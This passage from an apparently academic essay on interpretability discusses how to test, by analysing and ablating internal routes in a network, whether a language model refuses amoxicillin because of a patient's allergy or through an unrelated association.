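Internal evidence is still useful, even though the objection is correct. We can't learn from a pocket calculator's circuits that 7 plus 5 should be 12, but once we know some arithmetic, we can open the calculator and find out whether it adds numbers or looks up the answers in a table. In the same way, we can use pharmacology to decide which facts support withholding amoxicillin and how they combine, write this down as an algorithm, and only then examine the network. This test isn't circular, because the network may turn out not to implement the algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues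 took a similar precaution by labelling and grouping their features before they measured the effects of changing them.

The result does depend on the standard we choose. Our four-line algorithm would count against a model that approves amoxicillin because later testing has ruled the allergy out, so we would need to add such facts to it. Even with a complete standard, the result could be hard to interpret when both routes are active, as they were for Dallas. We could block each route in turn while the model processes the original note. If the refusal persists without the association but not without the comparison, the allergy was the model's reason. If the reverse is true, the causal chain was deviant. But the refusal might persist in both cases, either because each route was already enough or because one took over when we blocked the other. It might also disappear in both cases because it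 needs a contribution from each route. We can use pharmacology to identify the right route, but not to decide how much of the refusal must come from it before the allergy counts as the model's reason.
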